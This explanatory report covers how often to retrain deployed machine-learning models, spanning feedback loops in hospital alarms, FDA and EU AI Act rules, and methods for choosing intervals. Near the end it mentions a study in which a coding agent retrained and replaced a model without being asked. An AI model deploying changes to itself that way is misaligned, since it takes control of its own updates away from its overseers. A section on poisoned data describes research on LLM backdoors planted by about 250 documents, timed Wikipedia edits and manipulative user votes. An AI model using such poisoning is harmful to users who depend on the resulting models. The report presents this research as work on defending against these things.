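A low average error rate gives little protection when a single mistake can cause irreparable harm. Suppose a system makes 1,000 mistakes in a million decisions, an error rate of 0.1%. If each mistake has a 1% chance of causing irreparable harm, the chance that none of them does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. Retraining immediately after a disaster can't undo it, though it may prevent another.

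Plaut and colleagues therefore multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step instead of adding up losses. They let the system ask a human mentor what to do before it acts. They prove that, in general, a system must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. But if what is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones, and the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn, then over a long enough run the system becomes nearly as safe as the mentor while asking less and less often. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), describes the basic rule that the system acts alone in familiar situations and asks for help in unfamiliar ones.

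When a system asks for help, it can be corrected before it decides rather than after, so the retraining interval matters less. An operator can also redesign the setting so that a single mistake does less harm. Buhl and colleagues' research agent works in an offline data centre that the company resets after each run, perhaps every 12 hours. This is meant to ensure that the agent would need to take many bad actions within one run to do serious damage. They expect this won't be enough for the most dangerous future systems. For those, they suggest having the system generate several candidate actions and checking them before it carries one out.

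### Outcomes that arrive late

Even a model that trains continuously learns from outdated data when labels arrive late. Botos, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, using image models that updated at every step but received each label up to 100 steps late. On a stream of 39 million photos, accuracy was 20.2% with immediate labels and 11.7% with the longest delay. Extra training at each step recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

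Performance dropped most over the first few steps of label delay. It fell by 4.4 percentage points between no delay and ten steps, but by only 1.1 between 50 steps and 100. Speeding up the labels would therefore have helped most where they were already fairly quick. In a stream of yearbook portraits, men's appearance changed sharply in the 1970s. The model's performance dipped slightly and soon recovered when labels arrived immediately, but it fell further and recovered later when they arrived ten or 50 steps late.

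Botos and colleagues regained some of the lost accuracy by retraining on old labelled images that resembled the newest unlabelled ones. With a ten-step delay, this restored all of the lost accuracy on a set of landmark photos and a third of it on the 39 million photos. The method can't help with new kinds of cases that have no old examples.

An operator can also shorten the delay by training on an earlier sign of the outcome. A bank could use missed first payments instead of waiting years for defaults. But some people who miss a first payment go on to repay in full, so the bank would overlook more of the model's errors.

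### Poisoned data

*Data poisoning* means planting records to change the models that train on them. A short retraining interval lets such records into the live model sooner. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that one ordinary user's prompts and votes could change a feedback-trained model for everyone. The changes included false facts, invented financial news and less secure code. Votes like these could affect other users the same day on a five-hour cycle, whereas on a quarterly schedule they would usually sit in the log for weeks, where a check might find them.

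But an attacker can plan around a slow, predictable schedule. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied the copies of Wikipedia that many language models train on. At the time, English Wikipedia made these copies on the 1st and 20th of each month. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but if the site copies an article before they do, the copy keeps the bad edit permanently. Without making any edits themselves, Carlini and colleagues estimated that a well-timed attacker could have got bad edits into 6.5% of English articles, although bans and limits on editing would probably have prevented an attack on that scale.

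One proposed defence is to copy articles in random order, and another is to hold each copy back while trusted editors make corrections. Extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Neither defence would stop changes that look acceptable to a human editor.

An operator could hold data back without retraining less often, for example by deploying every hour but training each version only on records at least a day old. Moderators would still have a day to work, and an attacker would have no deadline to exploit. However, the operator would lose the freshest day of data, and a system like Composer would lose its on-policy data.

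Bad data may also have a large effect even when it makes up a tiny share of the total. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports what was then the largest data-poisoning experiment. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to give a model of any of these sizes a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular phrase. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, so the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

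The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and Anthropic describes the result as limited to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the effect would survive realistic safety training. Still, their results suggest that an operator can't rely on a large volume of clean data to dilute a few hundred bad documents. If each version starts from the previous version's parameters, the operator should count suspicious records across many batches, since a few in each could add up.

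Frequent retraining doesn't necessarily remove poison quickly either. In one of Souly and colleagues' experiments, further training on clean data weakened a backdoor only slowly. Retraining from scratch without the bad records works if the operator has found them all. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that this did poorly in tests on image classifiers when the operator had identified 80% or less of the poisoned data, even though only 1% of the training set was poisoned, because the new model learned the same fault from the records that remained. *Potion* (2024) reports that, across cases ranging from one identified record to all of them, full retraining removed about 41% of the poisoning, compared with 94% for a method that adjusted the existing model's parameters.

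For large language models, retraining from scratch is also slow. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimate that text planted on public web pages could get through collection and filtering in about 0.13% of the documents in a large web crawl, about twice Wikipedia's share of a modern training set. They warn that removing the effect may require retraining the model from scratch. In their experiments, which used planted text favouring one company over a rival, later training on clean conversations weakened the bias, but about 40% of it remained in the smallest model and less than 15% in one about ten times larger.

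Frequent small updates to a poisoned model may not clean it. Restoring a version saved before the poisoning would be much faster, but the operator would need to know when the first bad record arrived.

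## How do medicine and the law treat models that keep learning?

A hospital model that works well can distort the records used to train its successor, because doctors prevent some of the deaths it predicts. Several research groups have simulated this problem, but most kept the retraining interval fixed. American and European rules for models that change after approval let the developer choose the interval and focus on what the developer must show about each change.

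### When a correct warning looks like a mistake

Suppose 40 of every 100 intensive-care patients with a certain pattern of test results die under usual care. A model trained on their records warns doctors when a patient's predicted risk of death is above 30%, so doctors treat these patients earlier and only 20 die. The latest records now link the pattern to a 20% risk. If the hospital retrains the model on those records, the new version gives no warning and 40 in 100 die again. The next version, trained on records of those deaths, restores the warning.

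This is the same swing as in the school tutoring example, and half of the patients get no warning, whatever the retraining interval. The hospital can't see the mistake in its data, because it never learns what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues call this change in the recorded outcome a label inversion in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022). They simulated it with the records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. In one experiment, they divided a Boston hospital's intensive-care records into ten equal periods. After each period, they retrained a model that predicts death and reset its alarm threshold so that it would catch 90% of deaths.

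Even when doctors prevented only 5% of the correctly predicted deaths, the model raised many more false alarms. After one retraining, its specificity, the share of survivors who get no alarm, was 27%, compared with 44% for a model that had no influence on care. Averaged over all the retrainings, the figures were 48% and 60%. Most of the decline came in the first two or three rounds. The study's final version, published in a medical journal in 2023, put the loss of specificity after one retraining at 9% to 39%, according to I.M. Matters (2023), a magazine for internal-medicine doctors.

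Averted deaths may explain only part of this. The simulation also assumed that doctors neglected some patients the model had rated as safe, so that 1% of those who would have survived died. In a group of 1,000 patients of whom 100 would die, the model would correctly warn about 90, and doctors would save four or five of them. About four others would die from neglect. Those four looked healthy, so a model that has to catch 90% of deaths must now warn about many more healthy-looking people. However, Vaid and colleagues report that retraining impaired the model even with little or no neglect.

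The damage can also pass from one model to another. In a second experiment, a model that predicts kidney injury helped doctors prevent some injuries and the deaths that would have followed. At the lowest success rate, this removed 18 of the 1,074 deaths from the data used to train a new model for predicting death, and the new model's specificity fell from 63% to 58%. The hospital had never deployed the new model, so no retraining interval for it could have prevented the loss.

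Vaid and colleagues tried removing the affected patients from the training data, or marking them, but neither fully restored performance. Both methods require a record of which predictions doctors acted on. The researchers recommend that health systems promptly start tracking affected patients, according to *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, an article from their own institution, Mount Sinai.

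### False alarms that come true

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) studied a self-fulfilling loop in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*. A model wrongly predicts that a treatable patient will die. The doctors switch to palliative care, which relieves symptoms without trying to cure, and the patient dies. The false alarm now looks correct in the record, so the next model learns to raise more false alarms.

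They simulated this with about 31,000 intensive-care stays between 1996 and 2019, updating the model once a year. Without the feedback loop, a model updated every year did much better than one that was never updated. When doctors followed every prediction, the model that was never updated did better.

AUC, the measure used in the advertising tests, could fail to show the damage. In one run of 50 updates, AUC stayed stable while the rate of false alarms kept rising. AUC depends only on how patients' scores rank, so it doesn't change if all the scores rise without changing order and more patients cross the alarm threshold.

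Retraining on only the past year's records was one of the worst methods, and refitting on all the records, including those from before deployment, was one of the best. But earlier research that Adam and colleagues cite found that the past-year method adapted best when the same hospital switched to a new record system in 2008. The method that adapts best to outside drift can therefore also be the most exposed to the model's own errors.

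The researchers varied how often doctors followed the model, from half the time to always, while keeping the yearly retraining schedule the same. False alarms grew more slowly when doctors followed the model less often.

### A direct test of the interval

Two years later, in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, the same team (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) retrained a small neural network after every 500, 1,000 or 2,500 new patients, keeping the total number of patients the same. As a worst case, they assumed that every false alarm came true. One version of the model trained on all the records so far, and the other on a sliding window that started at 5,000 records and dropped old ones as new ones arrived.

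For a hospital with 500 new intensive-care patients a month, the schedules would look like this.

| New patients per update | Retraining interval | Updates until the window holds no records from before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 month | 10 |
| 1,000 | 2 months | 5 |
| 2,500 | 5 months | 2 |

The retraining interval made no significant difference to the final model when all the records were kept, but with the sliding window, the model deteriorated more when updates were more frequent. The same pattern appeared in a second dataset, used to predict people's incomes. Once the window contains only records that the model has influenced, each retraining passes on the previous model's errors with nothing to correct them, and a shorter interval means more retrainings in the same period.

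The test could not measure the main benefit of frequent retraining, because the researchers shuffled the hospital records to make equal batches, which removed any outside drift. The test also ended while about a fifth of the accumulated records still came from before deployment. A hospital that kept retraining for decades would dilute those records much further.

A higher alarm threshold also helped. A threshold that limited the initial false-alarm rate to 9% gave a better model in the long run than one that allowed 19%, although the model with the 19% rate scored higher at first on a standard measure of accuracy. Finding the corrupted records afterwards was much harder, and on a set of loan records, none of the three methods the researchers tried did better than chance.

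### Evidence from working hospitals

The simulations had to assume how often a warning changes what happens to a patient. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*. They studied CHARTwatch, a model that St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used since 2020 to predict which ward patients will deteriorate. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts, and whether they agreed was associated with what they did next.

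The researchers then simulated retraining with values based on that review. The most realistic case assumed that alerts saved about 10% of the patients who would otherwise have deteriorated. For CHARTwatch, contamination lowered AUC by less than 2% at any retraining interval, but the losses added up over time. This is milder than the 9.5% loss that Vaid and colleagues found after one retraining with half that success rate. Removing patients who had an alert but didn't deteriorate may reduce the contamination, but it also removes false alarms that the model needs to learn from.

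A hospital can also mistake a model's success for decay and retrain it unnecessarily. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, point out that the more harm a model prevents, the less accurate it appears. In their simulations, when a model raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the observed share of correct warnings was about 65% too low, although the model hadn't changed.

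They propose correcting the figure with an estimate of the deaths prevented:

true share of correct warnings = observed share + (deaths prevented per patient ÷ share of patients warned).

If a model warns about 100 patients and 20 of them die, the observed death rate is 20%. If treatment after the warnings prevented another 20 deaths, the rate without that treatment would have been 40%. To estimate how many deaths were prevented, the hospital has to account for everything that affects both who gets treatment and who recovers, and it can't check that it has. Withholding warnings from some patients at random is a more direct method, but it may put them at risk.

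High accuracy after deployment can also be misleading. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes models whose use harms patients without making the predictions less accurate. In the palliative-care example, a prediction that was wrong when it was made has come true by the time anyone checks it.

Outside drift still gives hospitals a reason to retrain. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* replayed six years of emergency-department records, from 2018 to 2023, with a model trained on the two years before. AUC, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.875 without retraining, 0.893 with half-yearly retraining and 0.892 with quarterly retraining, so halving the interval brought no further gain. As in the advertising replays, though, the models couldn't influence the records.

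### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to review a significant change to a medical device before the maker can sell the changed device. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the agency review planned changes in advance. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA's slides describe them as particularly helpful for AI devices, because such devices can learn and adapt.

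The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan cover three things:

- the changes the maker intends to make
- the methods it will use to develop, validate and introduce them
- an assessment of their impact

The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to market the device. The maker can then introduce the planned changes without a new application for each one.

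For example, the maker of a hospital alarm might plan to retrain it on new adult patients from the same kinds of ward. The plan could specify a test set that the model never trains on, a minimum sensitivity and a maximum rate of false alarms. The maker could deploy a retrained version if it met both limits; otherwise, the old version would stay in use. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some modifications still require a new submission. The maker couldn't rely on this plan to extend the alarm's use to children.

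The guidance gives no count of authorised devices that have a plan and names none that learns continuously. A device that changed after every patient would have to pass its tests after each change, so the maker would need to automate them.

The feedback studies expose a weakness in this kind of approval. If the test set comes from patients treated after deployment, the old model has influenced some of its labels. A retrained alarm that has stopped warning about patients whom doctors usually save would score well on that test. The maker could therefore follow its plan exactly and still deploy a more dangerous model. Testing on records from before deployment avoids this, but those records become less representative each year.

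### Feedback loops in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act has a rule about feedback loops. Developers of *high-risk* systems that continue to learn after reaching the market must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, and must take suitable measures against any loops that remain. The high-risk category includes models for scoring loan applicants but generally not video recommenders or coding assistants.

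The wording of Article 15 fits some feedback loops better than others. A false alarm that leads to a patient's death is a wrong output that corrupts later data, which is close to what the article describes. A correct warning that saves a patient also corrupts the data, but that output is harder to call biased.

It is also unclear which systems "continue to learn". One of the Act's introductory recitals explains the phrase as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A bank whose engineers retrain its credit model every quarter might argue that the model doesn't adapt automatically. But the loop between the bank's decisions and its data is the same whether engineers or software do the retraining.

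Article 43 of the EU AI Act treats planned changes much as the FDA does. A high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, before it reaches the market and again after any substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, a change doesn't count as substantial if the developer specified it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

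The duty on feedback loops doesn't apply yet. It was due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed it with an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act containing Article 15. The law firm VdA gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products or serving as their safety components.

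### Updates to general-purpose models

Large language models come under separate EU rules, and developers can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. The code's safety chapter covers only the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. A company that signs it writes a report on each model explaining why its risks are acceptable.

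The company must revise the report if a change seriously undermines that explanation, for example if further training gives the model new capabilities. If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment and the revised report before releasing the changed model. For its most capable models, it must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months, unless an exception applies, such as when the model hasn't changed.

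These duties suit occasional large updates better than constant small ones. A model on a five-hour cycle would go through nearly 880 versions in six months. To catch small changes that add up, the company would have to compare each version with the one it last assessed.

### Reward reports

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposed a document that changes along with the AI system it describes, whereas most documentation for AI models describes a finished product. This *reward report* records what the system is optimising for, which kinds of feedback it uses, which performance measures the designers considered, and why they made those choices. It also states when the designers will revise it, for instance after they evaluate how the deployed system has performed.

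The proposal began with reinforcement learning but is meant to apply more widely. Its argument is that when engineers repeatedly adjust an ordinary model in response to its results, the company is in effect doing reinforcement learning by hand. A later paper, *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022), works through an example for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta.

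*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) explains two of a report's six sections. The "optimization intent" section covers performance measures and the ways the system might fail. The "institutional interface" section identifies the outside organisations the system will deal with and explains how it will remain accountable to them.

A reward report for Cursor's Composer could have stated that part of the reward depended on the model's edits, and that the designers expected the share of responses with edits to stay roughly constant. When that share fell, the engineers could have compared it with the written expectation. They would then have added an entry explaining the new reward. The reward changes much less often than the model, so the report doesn't need an entry for every five-hour deployment, which would soon be more than people can review.

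Gilbert and colleagues wanted regulators to use the reports for continuous oversight in safety-critical fields, and they wanted outside auditors and courts to be able to examine them. Neither the FDA's plans nor the AI Act requires such a report. A developer could still include the same information in a change control plan, so that the regulator would see the developer's expectations before the system starts to learn.

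### Who sets the interval

Each of these rules imposes duties for certain changes, but none specifies how often to retrain. The only fixed period is for a report.

| Rule | What the developer must do | Fixed period |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | Validate each planned change as the plan describes | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Control feedback loops, and get a new assessment for substantial changes not fixed in advance | None |
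| EU code of practice | Reassess the risks before releasing a change that undermines the last assessment | Updated report at least every six months for the most capable models |
| Reward report (proposal) | Revise the report when its own conditions are met | Chosen by the designers |

The rules still affect the interval indirectly, because each check takes time. If a device maker needed a new FDA review for every retrained model, submitted the models one at a time, and waited five months for each review, it could deploy at most two or three versions a year. With an approved plan, the limit would be the time needed to collect data and run the tests. A maker could also write a schedule into its plan, such as retraining every six months, but the plan would then cover only updates that followed the schedule.

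There is no maximum interval between updates either. A developer that never changes its model avoids the duties that a change would bring, even if changes in the outside world are making the model less accurate. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to monitor performance for as long as a system is in use, which may reveal the decline. But when a hospital alarm leads staff to prevent the deaths it predicts, ordinary monitoring would show a decline even if the model had not become worse.

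## How should the interval be chosen?

Regulators leave the interval to the developer, and no standard method exists for choosing it. The procedure described here combines the findings so far, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The operator starts by measuring how strongly and how quickly people respond to the model. It then looks for an interval long enough to collect the records it needs and check each version, but short enough to keep up with outside drift. If no interval does both, the operator has to change something else, such as how many users get each new version.

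### Estimating feedback strength from three models

Hardt shows that three successive models are enough to calculate the feedback strength. For a single prediction and no penalty in training,

feedback strength = (third prediction − second) ÷ (second − first).

In the cooking clip example, the model predicts 6 minutes, then 5, then 4.5. The changes are −1 and −0.5, so the ratio of the second to the first gives a feedback strength of 0.5. The part of watch time that the model doesn't affect is 5 − 0.5 × 6 = 2 minutes, and the stable prediction is 2 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 4 minutes. The operator can deploy that prediction immediately instead of approaching it over many rounds. If training includes a penalty of size d, the operator multiplies the ratio by 1 + d to get the feedback strength.

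The calculation also works when each retraining changes the predictions more than the last. Predictions of 4, 5.2 and 6.64 change by 1.2 and then by 1.44, which gives a feedback strength of 1.44 ÷ 1.2 = 1.2, so two retrainings are enough to detect a runaway loop.

Outside drift distorts the estimate of feedback strength, whose true value here is 0.5. Suppose people become more interested in cooking between the second and third models, and the unaffected part rises from 2 minutes to 2.5. The third prediction is then 2.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 5, the same as the second, so the estimated feedback strength is zero. If the unaffected part falls to 1.5 instead, the third prediction is 4 and the estimate is 1, which would mean that no stable prediction exists.

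The estimate also fails if people are still adjusting. The navigation app that retrained every 12 minutes predicted savings of 5, 4.71 and 4.51 minutes. Those figures give a feedback strength of about 0.7, but the true value was −2. An operator who trusted the estimate would think it safe to retrain once a day, but daily retraining would cause growing swings. The operator has to keep each model live for several response times while measuring, even if it plans to retrain faster later.

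To find the response time, the operator can give one group of users a fixed new version and watch how long their behaviour keeps moving away from everyone else's. Response times vary greatly. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a test in a Microsoft application with about 300,000 users in each group. Users adjusted measurably to a new start page in the first week, and the effect had disappeared by the end of the third week. But *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) cites a YouTube experiment with more varied recommendations whose effect was still growing after four months. It also cites an experiment at Pandora, a music service, where the effect of changing the number of adverts could more than double between two months and a year. With responses that slow, measuring three models would take years, and outside drift would probably spoil the result.

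### Testing for influence with random predictions

An operator can separate its own influence from outside drift by assigning predictions at random, because outside drift affects every group equally. The detection method that Gower-Winter and colleagues published in 2024 instead uses the fixed, regularly swapped pattern described earlier, which gives opposite predictions to neighbouring ranges of one input, such as income. The test then compares the first and last 100 of every 1,000 or so records to see whether a prediction made similar cases more common.

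The method detected nearly all the drift that the researchers added to data on loans and water quality, except at the weakest setting. It failed on credit-card data in which only 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent. It also worked less well when a model that caused its own drift handled a quarter of the cases. Such a model soon brings the population to a stable state, after which there is no change left to detect, so the best time to test is before that happens.

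An ordinary detector that tracked prediction errors missed the performative drift completely, because the drift didn't make the model's predictions worse.

A simpler test can run before any model is live. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, assign one of two predictions to each case at random and compare the outcomes. If the outcome occurs at rate p under one prediction and q under the other, they estimate that each group needs at least

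3.84 × [2(p + q) − (p + q)²] ÷ [2(p − q)²]

cases for a test at the usual 5% significance level.

| Outcome rates under the two predictions | Cases per group |
|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 190 |
| 5% and 4% | 3,300 |
| 50% and 49% | 19,200 |

With these numbers, the expected difference only just reaches significance, so the test would miss a real effect about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes roughly twice as many cases. A busy website can collect those in minutes, but a hospital with ten relevant patients a week would need about nine months even for the first row. The hospital also couldn't ethically give patients random predictions that affect their treatment.

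Gower-Winter and Krempl also tried the test on clicks from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion shop that had placed some recommendations at random. Using all the data, they found that placement affected clicks in the men's section but not in the women's. The effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000. The method doesn't deal with label delay, so a bank would have to wait until its loans had been repaid or had defaulted.

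Old logs are a poor substitute for random assignment. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats past predictions as an input and tries to learn their effect on outcomes. This works only if the logs let an operator separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of the facts it was based on. An operator that ignores past predictions and learns only from those facts will make an unavoidable error, which grows as the new model's predictions move further from the old model's.

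### Keeping some people outside the loop

A *holdout set* is a group of people whose treatment the model doesn't influence and whose records the operator uses to train the next version. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, worked out how large the group should be for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, which prevents some cases and makes these women's risk look lower in the records.

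The example assumes 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new version of the score every five years. The best holdout size was about 10,300 of the 400,000 women by one method and 13,300 by another, and the expected number of cases was almost the same for both. Retraining every year would mean drawing each holdout set from a fifth as many women, so a larger share would have to go without the score.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues defend withholding a useful score, which may seem unethical, by arguing that the alternatives make the score less accurate for everyone. In their example, a patient's risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. Repeated retraining might settle on a score of 30%, which leads to milder treatment and leaves the patient with a 30% risk. The score is correct, but the patient is worse off than with full treatment.

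The comparison fails if doctors apply what they learn from the score to patients in the holdout set. A similar problem arises when two versions of a recommender train on data from each other's users. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) found evidence of this in a system with millions of users. Training each version only on its own group's data avoids the problem, but each version then has less data and the results are noisier.

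### A calendar or a trigger

Once the operator knows how the loop behaves, it can weigh the cost of a stale model against the cost of a new one. Ploshkin and colleagues chose daily retraining after measuring their model's daily loss of accuracy, and a simple formula can turn such a measurement into an interval. If staleness costs g dollars a day more for each day since the last deployment, and each deployment costs c dollars, the average daily cost of an interval of T days is

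c ÷ T + gT ÷ 2,

which is lowest when T = √(2c ÷ g).

With g = $200 and c = $400, the best interval is two days. If a proper check of each version adds $10,000, the best interval rises to about ten days. The formula covers only outside drift, so the operator still has to make sure the feedback loop is stable at that interval.

The alternative to a calendar is a trigger, which starts retraining when a monitor detects a problem. Dasari compared the two in simulations that allowed only 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. One trigger responded to a high error rate and the other to a statistical change in the errors. The table shows the share of correct predictions after the drift began, for a model that didn't change between retrainings.

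| Drift | Calendar | High error rate | Statistical change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 70.3% | 61.8% | 61.4% |
| Gradual | 71.2% | 61.4% | 55.2% |
| Recurring | 56.0% | 60.1% | 57.8% |

The error-rate trigger used up most of its retrainings on random noise before the drift began. The statistical trigger often missed gradual drift. The triggers did better on recurring drift, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

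Slower training and deployment raised the error-rate trigger's accuracy after sudden drift from 49.3% to 71.7%, because the trigger could no longer use up its retrainings so quickly. This suggests setting a minimum wait between triggered retrainings. Dasari proposes adding triggered retrainings to a regular schedule, but didn't test this.

A trigger can also account for costs. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that forecasts the errors of the current model and of possible replacements, then retrains if that is likely to lower the total cost. The method expresses the cost of one retraining as a ratio, α. At α = 0.9, a retraining costs as much as getting 90% of one period's predictions wrong.

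On electricity-price data with α = 0.9, their method retrained 0.1 times on average and had a total cost of 2.69, while a standard drift detector retrained once and had a total cost of 3.27. At α = 0.1, the method retrained 2.5 times, while the detector still retrained once because its rule does not depend on cost. With perfect foresight, the method would have retrained 5.6 times, so it still retrained too rarely. The method had the lowest total cost on six of the seven datasets.

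Regol and colleagues also give a quick way to rule out retraining. Over T periods, the best schedule has at most T − √(α ÷ L) retrainings, where L is the most that the error can change when the training data are one period newer. With eight periods, α = 0.9 and L = 0.01, this bound is negative, so the best schedule has no retraining.

When a trigger goes off, there may be too little new data to learn from. *When to Retrain after Drift* (2026) proposes a test of whether enough has arrived. Models retrained this way generally matched or beat models that made small updates continuously, which were sometimes unstable after sudden drift. Dasari's results, from a simple linear model, suggested the opposite.

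These studies all assume that the drift comes from outside the system. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) points out that when drift is performative, each update can cause new drift that requires another update. For example, a hospital alarm that saves patients would look inaccurate because the deaths it predicted didn't happen. This would trigger retraining, which would teach the alarm to stop warning about such patients.

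A holdout set can prevent this. The hospital computes predictions for the holdout patients but keeps those predictions hidden from everyone. If they are still accurate, the apparent decline among the other patients is probably due to the treatment they received, and the hospital should keep the model. If accuracy has fallen in both groups, outside drift is the more likely cause, and the hospital should retrain.

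### Using more than one interval

An operator can train more often than it deploys. For example, it might train a candidate every night but deploy one only once a month, or sooner if a candidate beats the live model by a set margin. The feedback loop then completes only about once a month, but a recently trained replacement is always ready. This doesn't suit a system that needs on-policy data from real users.

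Different parts of a model can also have different intervals, as in ByteDance's recommender. *DriftGuard* (2026) applies this to models trained across many separate devices. It retrains a small set of parameters for a group of devices when their data drift, and the whole model only when overall accuracy falls sharply. In one test, it retrained the whole model once, compared with 13 times for the strongest alternative. It cut the resources used for retraining by up to 83%, with similar or better accuracy. The frequently updated parts still have their own feedback loop, which the operator has to measure separately.

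In a staged release, a few users get the new version first. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) studies how well such a trial predicts the error after full release. Its examples are a navigation app that starts with selected users in San Francisco and a German employment agency that starts with selected job centres.

A small trial can hide feedback when users affect one another. On the side road, each minute of predicted saving reduces the actual saving by two minutes if every driver sees the prediction. If only one driver in 20 sees it, the feedback strength is about −0.1 instead of −2, and the app settles at a saving of nearly 11 minutes. After full release, the stable saving is 4 minutes, and slow retraining causes growing swings. Releasing the app to all drivers in one town would be a better test.

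The operator can also limit how far a version moves from a fixed reference. For the clip with a feedback strength of 1.2, predictions grew from 4 minutes to 8.4 in three rounds. A penalty of 0.5 on the squared distance from the *previous* version only slows the growth, to 4, 4.8, 5.7 and 6.7. The same penalty on the distance from a *fixed* prediction of 4 gives 4, 4.8, 5.4 and 6.0, and the predictions eventually settle at 8. With a penalty of 1, they settle at 5.5. The fixed reference stops the runaway growth, but it also limits how far the model can follow real changes in people's tastes, so someone has to review the reference from time to time.

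Finally, the operator can require a person to approve each deployment. In September 2026, Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reported that a coding agent can retrain and replace a model without being asked to. Permission to train should therefore not include permission to deploy.

### Two worked choices

The following cases use invented figures for a news site and a coding assistant.

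| | News recommender | Coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Minutes for clicks, months for reading habits | Seconds for accepting an edit, weeks for deciding what to delegate |
| Label delay | Minutes | Minutes for a bad edit, months for a security hole |
| Feedback strength | 0.6 | Unknown |
| Review capacity | One editor for an hour each morning | Three people, 120 hours a week |
| Cost of a fault | Usually a wasted click | Insecure code that remains after a rollback |
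| Interval | One day | One week |

The news site has to show new stories quickly. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (2025) calls freshness the top challenge for news because readers who can't find breaking stories may lose trust in the site. It describes a system that refreshes its model hourly, but a site can also rank new stories without retraining each time. *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks* (2020) describes one that trained a model each night on the past seven days of clicks and used it to produce new rankings every hour.

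The invented site placed stories at random in a small share of visits and measured a feedback strength of 0.6. At that strength, the loop settles at any interval, and daily retraining removes 97% of an initial mistake within a week. The choice of interval therefore depends more on how many records each version trains on. Suppose a typical story gets 10,000 views a day and a click rate of 5%. If each version trains only on clicks since the last one, the sampling formula given earlier gives a typical error of about 0.3 percentage points with daily retraining and 1.3 with hourly retraining. Hourly retraining would also leave the editor no time to check most versions.

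The site should therefore deploy a new model daily and update its rankings hourly. It should also keep a comparison group for several months, because reading habits change too slowly to show up in a daily check. If the model handled new stories badly, the site could update the parameters for individual stories every hour. If the feedback strength for some kind of story were above 1, changing the interval wouldn't stop the growth, so the site would need a penalty or a fixed reference. For stories where a mistake could be dangerous, such as medical advice, an editor should approve each recommendation.

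Review takes longer for the coding assistant. Finding a fault present in one training example per thousand takes about 100 hours of reading, so three reviewers can check one batch a week. Security holes may take months to appear, so users' reactions won't reveal them in time, and deploying more often would do little to end the harm sooner.

Staged release limits the damage from a faulty version. Suppose a new version puts a security hole in one edit per thousand, and users accept a million edits a day. Full release would produce 4,000 holes in four days, while release to 1% of users for two days and 10% for the next two would produce 220. The four days also give security testers time to examine real edits. A weekly schedule has time for these stages, but a five-hour one doesn't unless several versions overlap.

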